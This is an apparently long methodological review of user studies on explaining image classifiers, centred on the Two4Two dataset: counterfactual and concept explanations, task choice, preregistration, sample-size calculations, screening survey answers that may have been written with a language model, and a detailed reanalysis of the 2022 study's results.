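Participants did far worse with these concepts than with the baseline grid, but the weak correlations make it hard to say how much the type of explanation contributed. Before the study, the researcher can replace the layer's activations with S × P, run the remaining layers and count how often the model's answer stays the same, as Zhang and colleagues do for their own method. She can also compare each concept's strength with the saved attribute values. If no concept varies with the animal's colour, even a careful participant will struggle to discover the colour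 bias from the display.

### Reading the attributes off the counterfactuals

For counterfactuals, the researcher needs to know which attributes change along each row. Sixt and colleagues measured this with a second network, trained on unbiased images to estimate attribute values. Biased images might have taught it to infer an animal's shape from its legs. They ran this check after the study, while trying to explain why some participants had thought the background was relevant, but it would have been more useful beforehand.

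They applied the second network to series of counterfactuals that covered 99% of the model's range of logits, and subtracted the lowest estimate from the highest in each series. The table shows the averages of these differences. The last two columns are calculated from the attributes' ranges and the published errors of the second network.

| Attribute | Average change | Share of the attribute's range | Typical error of the estimate |
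|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 0.662 | 66% | 0.030 |
| Block shape | 0.624 | 62% | 0.033 |
| Animal colour | 0.440 | 44% | 0.023 |
| Pitch | 0.186 | 18% | 0.030 |
| Position X | 0.105 | 13% | 0.021 |
| Position Y | 0.103 | 13% | 0.020 |
| Yaw | 0.102 | 2% | 0.047 |
| Bending | 0.059 | 9% | 0.014 |
| Background colour | 0.045 | 5% | 0.011 |
| Roll | 0.003 | 0.2% | 0.024 |

The averages are not directly comparable because the attributes have different ranges, and the angles are in radians. The change in pitch, for example, is about 11°.

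The three attributes marked as relevant in the answer key change most, as they should, but attributes the model hardly uses also change. The background changed by only 5% of its range on average, yet participants judged its relevance less accurately with counterfactuals than with the baseline grid. Its colour fills much of the picture, so even a slight change can be noticeable. The change also varied between series, with a standard deviation of 0.044, and a participant who sees ten rows may remember the one in which the background changed most.

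Some of the measured drift may come from errors in the estimates, because subtracting the lowest estimate from the highest uses the two most extreme values. To find out how much, the researcher can render rows in which only the legs move and run the same check on them. Any change in the second network's estimates for the background must then be an error.

Another problem is that the second network's mean squared error for roll was 0.00056, practically the same as the variance of roll in the dataset (0.0236² ≈ 0.00056). A network that predicted zero roll for every image would have done equally well. The tiny change of 0.003 is therefore no evidence that the counterfactuals left roll unchanged. The researcher should compare each error with the attribute's variance before she trusts the estimates.

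How much an attribute changes also doesn't show how important it is. Shape changes more than colour, although the trained model relies more on colour by every measure in the attribute ground truth. This may be because the network learned to produce images like those in the training set, where block shape usually follows the legs' position. When a counterfactual moves the legs from one class to the other, the blocks may change with them. The colour bias nearly disappears for animals with clear legs, so colour would be less likely to change too. A participant who ranked the attributes by how much they changed would wrongly place shape above colour.

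If the check reveals visible drift, the researcher can take smaller steps or retrain the network. Leaving out the worst rows would also make the display clearer, but it would make the method look better to participants than it is.

### Do the displays favour one method?

The 2022 study put counterfactuals into the same columns as the baseline grid, so participants in both groups could see how the model's score related to the pictures. The concept display was not sorted by score, so the concept group had both a different type of explanation and less information about the model's answers. The study cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Adding the concept highlights to the images in the baseline grid would have kept the scores visible.

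In Colin and colleagues' comparison, every group saw the model's predictions, and some groups also saw a saliency map. This design tests whether an explanation adds anything to ordinary examples. Sixt and colleagues instead replaced the examples, which tests which of two displays is more useful when people have time for only one. Both designs are reasonable, but a method could add something to the examples and still be less useful than the examples when shown alone.

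Researchers also disagree about how far to adapt a display to its method. Colin and colleagues object to simplifying complicated explanations for a study, because complexity is a property of the method and hiding it makes the comparison unfair. But every method needs some display, and a poor one can hide useful information. Sixt and colleagues leave open which display suits each method best. The fairest approach is probably to leave each explanation's content unchanged and to improve each display over the same number of pilot rounds.

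### Newer methods on controlled images

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested newer counterfactual methods on Square, a synthetic dataset. Each image shows a square on a plain background, and four numbers set the square's brightness, its two coordinates and the background's brightness. The square's brightness is the intended clue to the class, but they planted a correlation with the background, and the network learned to rely on the background instead.

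They compared their method, SCE, with three others that also keep the counterfactuals realistic by using diffusion models, a type of image generator. They counted how often each method changed the classifier's answer.

| Method | Answers changed on Square | Answers changed on smiling faces |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 99% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 100% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 100% |
| SCE | 100% | 81% |

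The three older methods did very well on photographs of faces but mostly failed on the much simpler squares. Bender and colleagues attribute this to the search getting stuck where small changes to the image barely affect the classifier's output. SCE avoids this by searching with a smoother copy of the classifier. Without the smoothing, it changed only 2% of the classifier's answers on Square. A researcher who wants to use such a method on Two4Two should therefore first check that it produces counterfactuals. At a success rate of 3.4%, she would need about 300 starting images to fill ten rows, and the animals it worked on might be unusual.

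SCE also makes several counterfactuals for the same image and prevents later ones from repeating earlier changes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise recommends a set of counterfactuals that together reveal all the relevant features. The Two4Two counterfactuals lack this variety because every row follows the same direction w and tends to change legs, shape and colour together. Separate rows for colour and legs might make the colour bias easier to notice.

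Bender and colleagues tested this with a simulated user instead of people. The simulated user knew the correct answers, inspected the counterfactuals and supplied corrections for retraining the network. With SCE, retraining removed 93.4% of the network's errors on Square, compared with 9.3% for the next best method. The counterfactuals therefore contain useful information, but people may not find it because, unlike the simulated user, they can overlook a faint change or mistake an irrelevant one for a clue.

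Other recent methods have mostly used photographs or medical images. *DifCluE* (2025) moves along the direction of a linear classifier, much like the Two4Two counterfactuals, but uses a separate image generator and face photographs. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, evaluate their method on three medical datasets. The method compares the images of two classes without using a classifier, which makes it less sensitive to the classifier's biases and therefore less suited to finding them. On Two4Two, it would probably show blocks changing from cubes to spheres whether or not the trained model had learned to use shape.

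Mirhaji and colleagues, who work on concept methods, tested their logical rules only by computation. Researchers could use Two4Two to compare these newer methods directly with the older ones if they first measure what each explanation changes or highlights, then show each one beside the same baseline grid.

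## Choosing the participants' task and running the study

Once the explanations and the baseline grid are ready, the researcher has to decide what participants should do with them, and that choice determines what a good score means.

| Task | What participants do | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what an explanation shows | Say what changes along a row of counterfactuals, or match images to a concept | People can read the display | They may still learn nothing about the model |
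| Forward prediction | Predict the model's answer for a new image | People can anticipate the model | They may do so without noticing a bias |
| Judging fitness for deployment | Approve or reject the model for use | People would object to a faulty model | The answer also depends on how much bias they tolerate |
| Trust ratings | Rate how much they trust the model | People feel confident in the model | Trust can be high because people missed a bias |
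| Bias discovery | Say which attributes the model uses | People know what the model relies on | A list of attributes helps them, and they can guess |

### Why the 2022 study chose bias discovery

In some earlier studies, participants named the property, such as smiling, that changed along a series of faces, or assigned images to a concept. Sixt and colleagues consider such tasks too simple because they do not measure insight into the model. A participant can see that the animals in a row turn from red to blue even if the classifier ignores colour. Naming the change is still useful in a pilot, since people who can't see what changes in a counterfactual can't use it to discover a bias.

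With Two4Two, participants can do well at forward prediction without knowing the model's biases. By the earlier calculation, someone who judges the animals by their legs alone can classify up to 96.2% of them correctly, and the 2022 model classified 96.7% correctly. At that accuracy, the two can disagree on at most 3.8% + 3.3% = 7.1% of the images, so this person would predict at least about 93% of the model's answers without knowing that colour or block shape matters. To test knowledge of the biases, the researcher would have to select images in which the biased attribute changes the model's answer.

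The husky and wolf test mentioned earlier follows this principle. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a doctoral thesis, explains that the classifier had learned from a biased set of images, so participants who relied only on their knowledge of the animals would predict its answers badly.

Asking participants whether a model is fit for use is a poor way to measure their understanding, although it seems closer to a real decision. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants approved models even when they knew that the models were biased, perhaps because they thought a biased sorter of toy animals would do no harm. A participant who has found every bias can therefore give the same answer as one who has found none.

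Trust ratings are even harder to interpret. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five tools for visualising explanations of biased models and found that the better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, because clearer visualisations made them more aware of its bias. When the researchers made the model fairer, trust rose even though people still understood it well. Treating higher trust as a success would therefore have favoured the visualisations that people understood least. Sixt and colleagues add that many things besides the explanation influence trust. Researchers can instead observe whether people follow an AI's wrong advice, but this requires a different kind of study.

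Sixt and colleagues chose bias discovery because lay people can do it and the researcher can check their answers against the model's behaviour. In his dissertation, Schüßler likewise argues for measuring how well people can reason about a model. Of the five tasks, bias discovery tests that ability most directly, but it does not show what people would do with their knowledge.

### What a yes-or-no answer costs

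The five questions in the 2022 study named the attributes, and participants could consult the explanation while answering. Someone who had never thought about block shape could therefore go back to the images and check it when the question came up. The score measures how well people can test a suggested attribute, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves. Outside a study, someone inspecting a classifier rarely has a list of attributes to check. The format also can't reveal mistaken beliefs about attributes that the questions leave out, such as the animal's position in the frame.

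Participants could also get answers right without using the explanation. Random guessing would give an average score of 50%, and answering "relevant" every time would give 60%, because three of the five attributes count as relevant. The tutorial had also taught participants that the legs distinguish the two animals, so they could answer the question about the legs from memory. The researcher should therefore report results for each attribute separately, along with how often participants wrongly called an irrelevant attribute relevant.

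A researcher can reduce the influence of a list of named attributes by first asking an open question, such as "What does the system use to tell the animals apart?", and showing the list on a later page. Open questions are much harder to answer, as they were for most participants in the study by Baer and colleagues, even with perfect heatmaps. They also take longer to score, because at least two people should code the answers independently.

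A finer rating scale lets participants show how sure they are, so someone who is fairly sure about colour can give a different rating from someone who is guessing. In their 2021 study, Schuessler and colleagues asked participants to form their own hypotheses about the model and then rate the plausibility of given hypotheses on a seven-point scale. To report the share of correct answers, however, the researcher has to decide beforehand which ratings count as "relevant".

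### Pilots and preregistration

Sixt and colleagues revised their design in more than ten pilot studies. Pilots show which instructions people misread and how long they are willing to look at a display. Pilot participants must not take part in the main study because they already know the animals and may know the biases.

After the last pilot, the researcher should preregister the study. Without a public plan, she could look through the results and report only the comparisons that turned out well. Three groups form three pairs, so comparing each pair on five attributes gives 15 comparisons. If no explanation had an effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

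In the plan for the 2022 study, Sixt and colleagues specified the exact questions, the answer key, the number of participants and the statistical tests. They predicted that people would score higher with counterfactuals than with the baseline grid, and lower with concepts. The main measure was each person's share of correct answers. They later compared individual attributes as well, but stated that they had not planned this and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. For their separate study with 50 people, they had planned one-sided tests but reported two-sided ones, which is harmless because two-sided tests make significance harder to reach.

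Most of the exclusion rules left no room for judgement. Sixt and colleagues excluded people who

- skipped a video or failed a comprehension test twice
- took longer than 77 minutes
- used a screen less than 600 pixels wide or high
- answered the questions about the attributes in under 30 seconds
- withdrew their consent.

They also allowed themselves to exclude anyone whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding of the instructions. Two raters applied this rule and, after discussing their disagreements, removed 48 of the 240 people who had completed the main study. The losses differed across the three groups. A future plan should include examples of answers that count as a serious misunderstanding, so that the raters have less to decide after seeing the data.

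### Recruiting, teaching and paying participants

Sixt and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to speak fluent English, hold an academic degree and have had at least 90% of their previous work on the platform approved. These conditions probably improved the quality of the answers, but they also limit the results to graduates who are used to online studies. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the three displays.

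Each participant watched three videos, each under four minutes long, that introduced the two animals, machine learning and its biases, and the display the participant would use. The examples in the videos came from Two4Two but showed different biases from those in the test, so that participants could not simply repeat what they had heard. Sixt and colleagues made these example explanations by hand and idealised them. Idealised examples make a method easier to teach, but people may then expect the real explanations to be equally clear.

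A written summary and a comprehension test followed each video. Participants who failed could study the material again and retake the test once. In the main study, 145 of 385 people (38%) failed twice, skipped a video, ran out of time or withdrew. The researchers replaced them until 240 had finished.

Participants who passed the comprehension tests judged the five attributes and wrote a short justification for each answer. Each correct answer earned a £0.40 bonus, up to £2 on top of a base payment of £4.50. The bonus encourages people to look carefully but also rewards lucky guesses. Average pay was £11.45 an hour, which implies sessions of roughly half an hour. The UK minimum wage was £8.91 an hour at the time. People who failed a comprehension test received part of the payment, up to £3.50 if they reached the third test.

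Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 on the two studies, the pilots and software licences. They estimate that repeating both studies would cost £2,500 without the licences, and that testing one new method against the baseline would cost £1,400, including a new baseline group. Reusing the published baseline scores would be cheaper, but the two groups would then differ in when and how they were recruited, as well as in what they saw.

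### How many people to recruit

The 2022 plan sets the number at 80 people per group without giving a reason. A researcher can calculate the number she needs from the smallest difference she wants to detect. For a yes-or-no question, let p₁ and p₂ be the expected shares of correct answers in the two groups:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the expected difference is real.

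In the 2022 study, 59% of the baseline group and 82% of the counterfactual group answered the question about colour correctly. To detect a difference of this size, a new study would need:

n = 7.84 × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.23² ≈ 58 people per group

The table gives this calculation and two others. The third column assumes the researcher will exclude 20% of those who finish, as in 2022. The costs assume that the estimate of £1,400 was for two groups of 80, or £8.75 per person.

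| Expected correct answers | Needed per group | To recruit per group | Cost for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% and 82% | 58 | 73 | about £1,300 |
| 59% and 74% | 152 | 190 | about £3,300 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 245 | about £4,300 |

The second row is there because a difference found in one study is often smaller in the next, especially if the researcher picked it out because it was large. If the true difference in the colour question were 15 percentage points instead of 23, a study with 58 people per group would probably miss it.

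Testing several attributes also requires more people. If the researcher tests all five attributes and divides the 5% significance level equally among them, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.58, and the number of people needed to detect the difference between 59% and 82% rises from 58 to 86.

The average score across the five questions needs a different formula: the number of people per group is 2 × 7.84 × (standard deviation / difference)². If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a difference of 10 points takes 63 people per group, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes 251. The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption to check in a pilot.

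### When participants answer with a language model

Sixt and colleagues used the written justifications to find people who had misunderstood the task and to study how participants reasoned. They collected these answers before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022. A language model can write a fluent justification for a participant who hardly looked at the images, so raters might keep that participant and exclude an honest one who writes badly.

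How often participants appear to use language models depends heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) describe a survey about drones that they ran in the summer of 2025. They suspected anyone who admitted using a language model or who copied and pasted in certain ways, such as copying a question and pasting in a long text from elsewhere. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another platform for paid online work. The Prolific figure is based on only four of 50 people, so the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions.

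Researchers often look for unusually fast answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers online. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated text, and nearly two thirds of the 44 named fast completion as a sign of it. But the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes compared with six), although the difference was not significant. A 30-second minimum like the one in the 2022 study would therefore probably miss most of them.

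Comprehension tests may be better than expected at screening out participants who use language models. Language models easily passed the test in Xu and Malkin's survey, but only 67% of the participants suspected of using them did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users may have used a model for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

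Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* recommends questions that refer to the study's own material. A Two4Two study could ask participants to name the row that convinced them and describe what they saw in it. Such questions make it less convenient to cheat with AI, but current models can read a screenshot of the display. They might also identify the biased attributes from it, which would make the yes-or-no answers unreliable too. Researchers can gauge this risk before the study by giving their display to several models.

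Prolific advises telling participants not to use AI, as do Xu and Malkin. Prolific cites a study in which asking participants not to use it, and explaining why, reduced use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Such a request may also stop some AI agents that fill in surveys on their own. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested agents on a survey that included this request. An agent based on Claude refused all 30 times, while one from Perplexity completed the survey seven times out of 30. Newer agents may behave differently.

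Prolific recommends blocking copy and paste, but Xu and Malkin found that many people then gave useless answers. They tested blocking only on Mechanical Turk, where answers were already poor, and suspect it would work better elsewhere. For a study that depends on justifications, recording what people paste seems better than blocking it, because blocking removes the most useful evidence of AI use. The consent form should mention the recording.

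Prolific also offers automated checks for such behaviour, which work with Qualtrics, the survey software Sixt and colleagues used. According to Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks*, 98.7% of the answers flagged as AI-generated really are, and the check wrongly flags 0.6% of authentic ones. These figures come from the company's own tests, and the first depends on how common AI use is. If 8% of answers were AI-generated and the check caught them all, it would flag 8 of every 100 answers correctly and about 0.55 wrongly, so roughly one flag in 15 would be a mistake.

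Researchers therefore need to decide how to handle flagged answers before they start collecting data. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* distinguishes rejecting participants, which withholds payment and damages their record on the platform, from leaving their answers out of the analysis. It advises researchers not to reject anyone on suspicion alone, and to report results with and without the suspicious answers. Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) likewise warns that wrongly withholding payment harms real participants. For a bias-discovery study, it would be safest to base the main exclusions on the videos and comprehension tests, and to use the justifications only for a second analysis.

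If the justifications are essential, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest considering a laboratory or a supervised online session. Supervising participants one at a time, for half an hour each, would take 58 hours with two groups of 58, which is feasible for detecting a large difference, but 196 hours with two groups of 196.

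## Analysing the answers: what the Two4Two studies found

In 2021, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether people could find planted biases without any generated explanation. The model's training images had biases in the animal's colour and rotation. The researchers recruited 30 people with an academic degree and some mathematical training and showed them an early baseline grid of 150 images. Participants rated how plausible it was that the network used each of several patterns.

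Most of them (83%) confirmed that the network used the legs' position, but only 43% found the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. Most also rejected the two patterns that were supposed to be irrelevant (90% for one and 83% for the other). The researchers concluded that about half of the people who look at the grid will notice such a bias. This estimate is rough, because the 43% represents only 13 people and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Still, the result left room for a better explanation to improve on the grid.

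The paper is inconsistent about which patterns participants rejected as irrelevant. The method description lists the background and the shape of the blocks, while the results list the background and the posture. The paper also mentions six hypotheses but describes only five. Comparing new results with the 90% would require the original questionnaire.

### The preliminary study of 2022

Sixt and colleagues repeated the check with the 2022 dataset, in which colour and block shape were biased but rotation was not. Automatic checks removed 63 people. Of the 50 who finished, the researchers excluded seven because of their written answers, leaving 43, all of whom used the baseline grid with ten rows.

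Among participants, 86% judged the position of the legs correctly, 74% the block shape and 49% the colour. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would also produce about 49%. But only 14% called the background relevant and 28% the posture, so most of those who called colour relevant had probably seen something in the grid.

The researchers compared the attributes with exact McNemar tests, which suit two answers from the same person. The test counts only people who got exactly one of the two answers right, and measures whether they split more unevenly than expected by chance. Participants found colour significantly less often than the legs (p < 0.0001). Given the published percentages, a value this small is possible only if 16 people were right about the legs and wrong about colour, and nobody was right about colour and wrong about the legs. The difference between shape and the legs was not significant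 (p = 0.3036). The researchers had preregistered the prediction that at least one of the two biases would be harder to find than the legs, and the colour result confirmed it.

The paper says the researchers compared the legs with colour and with the background, but the preregistration names colour and shape. The p-value of 0.3036 must belong to the comparison with shape, because the same share of participants, 86.0%, was correct about the legs and the background, and a McNemar test on equal totals always gives p = 1. Schüßler repeats the mistake in his dissertation.

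### The main study

In the main study, Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to counterfactuals, concepts or the baseline grid, and kept 192 after reading their written answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Relevant" was the correct answer for legs, colour and shape, and "irrelevant" for background and posture.

| Display | People kept | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
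|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 of 80 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Baseline grid | 71 of 80 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 59 of 80 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |
| Baseline grid, preliminary study | 43 of 50 | 73.4 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 74.4 | 86.0 | 72.1 |

The paper's text gives 31.7% for concepts, but the table gives 32.2%. The table's figure matches its percentages for the five attributes, which correspond to 95 correct answers out of 295. With 60 participants instead of 59, the same 95 correct answers would be out of 300, or 31.7%, so the text may date from a slightly different set of exclusions.

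Because the scores did not follow a bell curve, the researchers used tests that compare ranks, as planned.

| Comparison | Result | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| All three displays, overall score | p < 0.001 | Yes |
| Concepts and baseline, overall score | p < 0.001, r = 0.778 | Yes |
| Counterfactuals and baseline, overall score | p = 0.441, r = 0.091 | Yes |
| Counterfactuals and baseline, legs | p < 0.001, counterfactuals better | No |
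| Counterfactuals and baseline, colour | p = 0.033, counterfactuals better | No |
| Counterfactuals and baseline, background | p = 0.033, baseline better | No |
| Counterfactuals and baseline, shape and posture | p = 1 for each | No |

The measure r gives the size of a difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants did much worse with concepts than with the grid, as the researchers had predicted, but they did not do significantly better with counterfactuals than with the grid.

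The unplanned results for single attributes are less secure, even though the researchers used the Holm method to raise the p-values to account for running eight tests. The published p-value for the legs looks too small. Fisher's exact test on the published shares gives about 0.002 before the adjustment and 0.01 after it, which is still significant. The researchers also planned to break down the results by participants' expertise in machine learning, but the paper does not include this breakdown.

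Both baseline groups saw the ten-row grid, yet the group in the main study scored about seven percentage points higher overall and 19 points higher on shape. The overall gap is twice the gap between counterfactuals and the baseline in the main study. Something other than the display must have caused it, whether chance, recruitment or the way the raters applied the exclusion rule. A researcher who tests a new method against the published baseline score could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the method.

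### More discoveries and more false alarms

The overall score gives equal credit for finding a bias and for dismissing an irrelevant attribute. The results look different when the two are scored separately, as in the following figures, which are calculated from the published table.

| Display | Relevant attributes found | Irrelevant attributes rejected | "Relevant" as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
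| Counterfactuals | 91% | 75% | 65% |
| Baseline grid | 79% | 83% | 54% |
| Concepts | 37% | 25% | 52% |

Counterfactuals led to more discoveries but also raised the false alarm rate from 17% to 25%. These effects partly cancel out in the overall score, to an extent that depends on the mix of relevant and irrelevant attributes in the questionnaire. With three relevant and two irrelevant attributes, counterfactuals had an advantage of 3.7 points. With two relevant and three irrelevant attributes and the same average rates, they would have had a disadvantage of 0.3 points.

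With counterfactuals, more people correctly called legs and colour relevant than with the grid, but more also wrongly called the background relevant. Judgements of posture were practically the same in both groups, and slightly fewer people called shape relevant with counterfactuals. If counterfactuals had simply made people readier to call things relevant, because something visibly changes in every row, the "relevant" answers for posture and shape would have risen too.

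The written justifications help explain the gain on colour. Many participants in all three groups expected that if the model used an attribute, it would hold for every image. One person in the baseline group had seen blue animals of both kinds and reasoned that, if colour mattered, "peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others thought in terms of likelihood. One participant in the counterfactual group wrote that Peekies were more likely, though not always, to be blue, and that colour might still help the system decide.

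All-or-nothing reasoning helps people find what defines a class, but it is poorly suited to finding a bias, which by design has exceptions. The grid contains many exceptions because it shows 50 different animals and the colour bias is weak outside the ambiguous band. In a row of counterfactuals, the same animal gradually changes from one colour towards another as the score changes, so a participant can see the connection within a single row without having to judge frequencies. This may be the main reason why 82% found the colour bias with counterfactuals and 59% with the grid, although the paper does not report how many people in each group used each kind of reasoning.

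The grid may also have misled people about the legs. Ten of the 71 people in the baseline group called the legs irrelevant, despite the tutorial. Some animals in the "unsure" column had clearly placed legs, which confused 14 participants and could lead people to think that the model ignores legs.

In their justifications, 29 people in the counterfactual group wrote that they saw no change in the background and judged it irrelevant. Another 21 saw a change, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that the background mattered, while nine considered the change too slight. The visible change therefore accounts for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers about the background in this group.

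The 12 had observed correctly, since the counterfactuals do shift the background slightly. People who looked less closely gave the right answer more often. Schüßler argues that the counterfactuals calculate relevance accurately but fail to communicate it. This understates the problem, because changing the background had no consistent effect on the logit. A background that shifts with the score therefore suggests a connection that hardly exists, and participants cannot tell this from the display.

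Whether finding more biases justifies more false alarms depends on whether people test their suspicions afterwards. Someone who wrongly suspects the background can change it and run the model again, but a bias that nobody suspects will not be tested. Counterfactuals may therefore be the better tool for a first search, even if their overall score is no higher.

### Why concepts scored below chance

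People in the concept group averaged 32.2%, whereas a group of 59 people who guessed would almost always average between 44% and 56%. The concept group must have drawn conclusions from the display, and those conclusions were mostly wrong. Four in five said the background was relevant and two thirds said the posture was, but fewer than half said the legs were and only a third said colour or shape was, which is nearly the reverse of the correct ranking.

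Sixt and colleagues had expected the concepts to fail on overlapping attributes. One participant had this problem, noting that a highlighted animal could indicate colour, shape or rotation. But an ambiguous display should make people unsure and bring their answers close to 50%, so it does not explain why the answers fell so far below that.

A better explanation is that participants reasonably expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, which it did not do. In their written answers, 38 people expressed this expectation. One participant who rejected the legs had expected only the legs and the ends of the spine to light up, but wrote that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". People with this expectation would reject the legs because they were never highlighted alone. They might still accept the background, because the highlighted regions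 came from a coarse grid of 8 by 8 cells and probably extended past the animal's outline.

The rule does not settle the other attributes. For those, participants had to compare the five example images of a concept. If the images differed in colour and block shape but showed the animal in a similar pose, participants would have had good reason to answer as they did. The chosen concepts correlated weakly enough with the logit to make this plausible, but nobody has checked which attributes the concepts tracked. Counting examples would not have helped either. Of the 35 participants who justified an answer by how often they had seen evidence for it, 20 were in the concept group.

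A score this far below chance is also a reason to check whether someone swapped "relevant" and "irrelevant" when coding the data. The justification about the legs is evidence against such a mistake, because the participant gave a reason for rejecting them. A researcher with all the justifications can settle this in a few minutes by comparing them with the recorded answers.

Schüßler cites later work by Ramaswamy and colleagues as a partial replication because it found that concepts offered no benefit over example images. That result supports the claim that concepts did not help. The stronger claim, that they mislead people, is based only on this study, which had 59 participants and used five concepts from one layer of one network.

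### Unequal exclusions

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers keep everyone in them. After reading the written answers, Sixt and colleagues excluded 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals, 9 of the 80 who saw the baseline grid and 21 of the 80 who saw concepts. Differences this large would arise by chance about one time in 20.

The written answers depend on the display. A person baffled by an explanation is more likely to write something that looks like a serious misunderstanding, so removing that person makes the explanation look clearer than it was. The raters also disagreed about some people. Before discussing these cases, their agreement was 0.643, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

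The paper does not report the excluded participants' answers. Among the participants kept, 51 of 62 judged colour correctly with counterfactuals, and 42 of 71 did so with the baseline grid. The table shows how adding the excluded participants back could have changed the result under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the excluded people | Correct on colour, counterfactuals | Correct on colour, baseline grid | Difference |
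|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 51 of 62 (82%) | 42 of 71 (59%) | 23 points |
| Half of them were right | 60 of 80 (75%) | 46.5 of 80 (58%) | 17 points |
| All of them were wrong | 51 of 80 (64%) | 42 of 80 (53%) | 11 points |
| Wrong with counterfactuals, right with the grid | 51 of 80 (64%) | 51 of 80 (64%) | None |

In the worst case, the advantage disappears. This is very unlikely, because it requires the people who misunderstood the instructions to always be right in one group and always wrong in the other. The middle rows are more realistic. If the excluded people were guessing, a 17-point difference would remain, but it would no longer be significant after adjusting for eight tests. The colour result is therefore a promising lead that a new study should test as its main prediction.

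Under the most unfavourable assumptions, the advantage of counterfactuals on the legs would reverse, to 78% against 88% with the grid, and their disadvantage on the background would shrink to 84% against 85%. The concepts group would still score lower than the baseline group, by 50% to 72% overall, even if all 21 people excluded from the concepts group had answered all five questions correctly and all nine excluded from the baseline group had answered them all wrongly.

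All 48 excluded people had finished the study, so their answers exist, and reporting the results with and without them would have replaced these bounds with actual numbers. Neither version would have included the 145 people who dropped out or failed a check before the end. These losses may also have differed between the groups, because the third video and its test dealt with the assigned display, but the paper gives only their total.

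### Why p = 0.441 does not show that two methods are equal

According to the abstract, counterfactuals "performed similarly as the baseline". Schüßler goes further in his dissertation and calls example-based explanations "just as effective" as more sophisticated methods. The test cannot support that claim. With a p-value of 0.441, a difference like the observed one would be unsurprising if the two displays were equally good, but also if counterfactuals were, say, five points better.

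An interval of plausible differences shows how much the study leaves open. It requires the spread of individual scores, which the paper does not state as a number. A standard deviation of 20 percentage points fits the published effect size well, and gives

standard error = 20 × √(1/62 + 1/71) ≈ 3.5 points

95% interval = 3.7 ± 1.96 × 3.5 ≈ −3 to +10 points

So counterfactuals could be slightly worse than the baseline grid or much better. If they were really five points better, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time.

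To show that two methods are about equally good, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, she chooses a margin, which is the largest difference she would consider too small to matter. She then calculates a 90% interval for the true difference and checks that all of it lies within that margin in either direction. For the 2022 study, the interval runs from about −2 to +9 points, which would fit within a margin of 10 points but not 5. Choosing a margin now would not show equivalence, because the result is already known.

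If the two methods really are equal, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of showing it is

n per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (standard deviation / margin)²

With a standard deviation of 20 points, a margin of 10 points requires about 69 people per group, and a margin of 5 points requires about 274. At the earlier estimate of £8.75 per person, the larger study would cost around £6,000 if a fifth of the participants were excluded.

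The two displays would not be interchangeable even if their overall scores passed an equivalence test, because the overall score combines the gain on colour with the loss on the background. The researcher should set separate equivalence margins for discoveries and false alarms.

Schüßler advises using example images whenever possible, since they are easy to produce and work with any model. This advice can be justified if examples are not much worse than the other method, which a researcher can check with a one-sided non-inferiority test. With a margin of 5 points, the test needs about 198 people per group. The 2022 data are consistent with a disadvantage of up to 9 points for the grid, so it is still undecided whether its convenience outweighs any disadvantage.

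## Measuring reliance on AI advice with a synthetic diagnosis task

Someone who knows which attributes a classifier uses may still accept its wrong answers. Measuring how often this happens requires a task in which people make decisions with an AI's advice. Two4Two is too easy for this, because people who look at the legs can classify nearly every picture without help. They would hardly need the AI's advice and would notice most of its mistakes.

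Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, therefore also required the task to be hard enough for people to benefit from help. He designed Blockies, the successor to Two4Two, to meet this requirement and used it to study whether people rely on an AI differently when more depends on their decisions. A revised version of the study appeared at the UMAP conference in 2026.

### The diagnosis task

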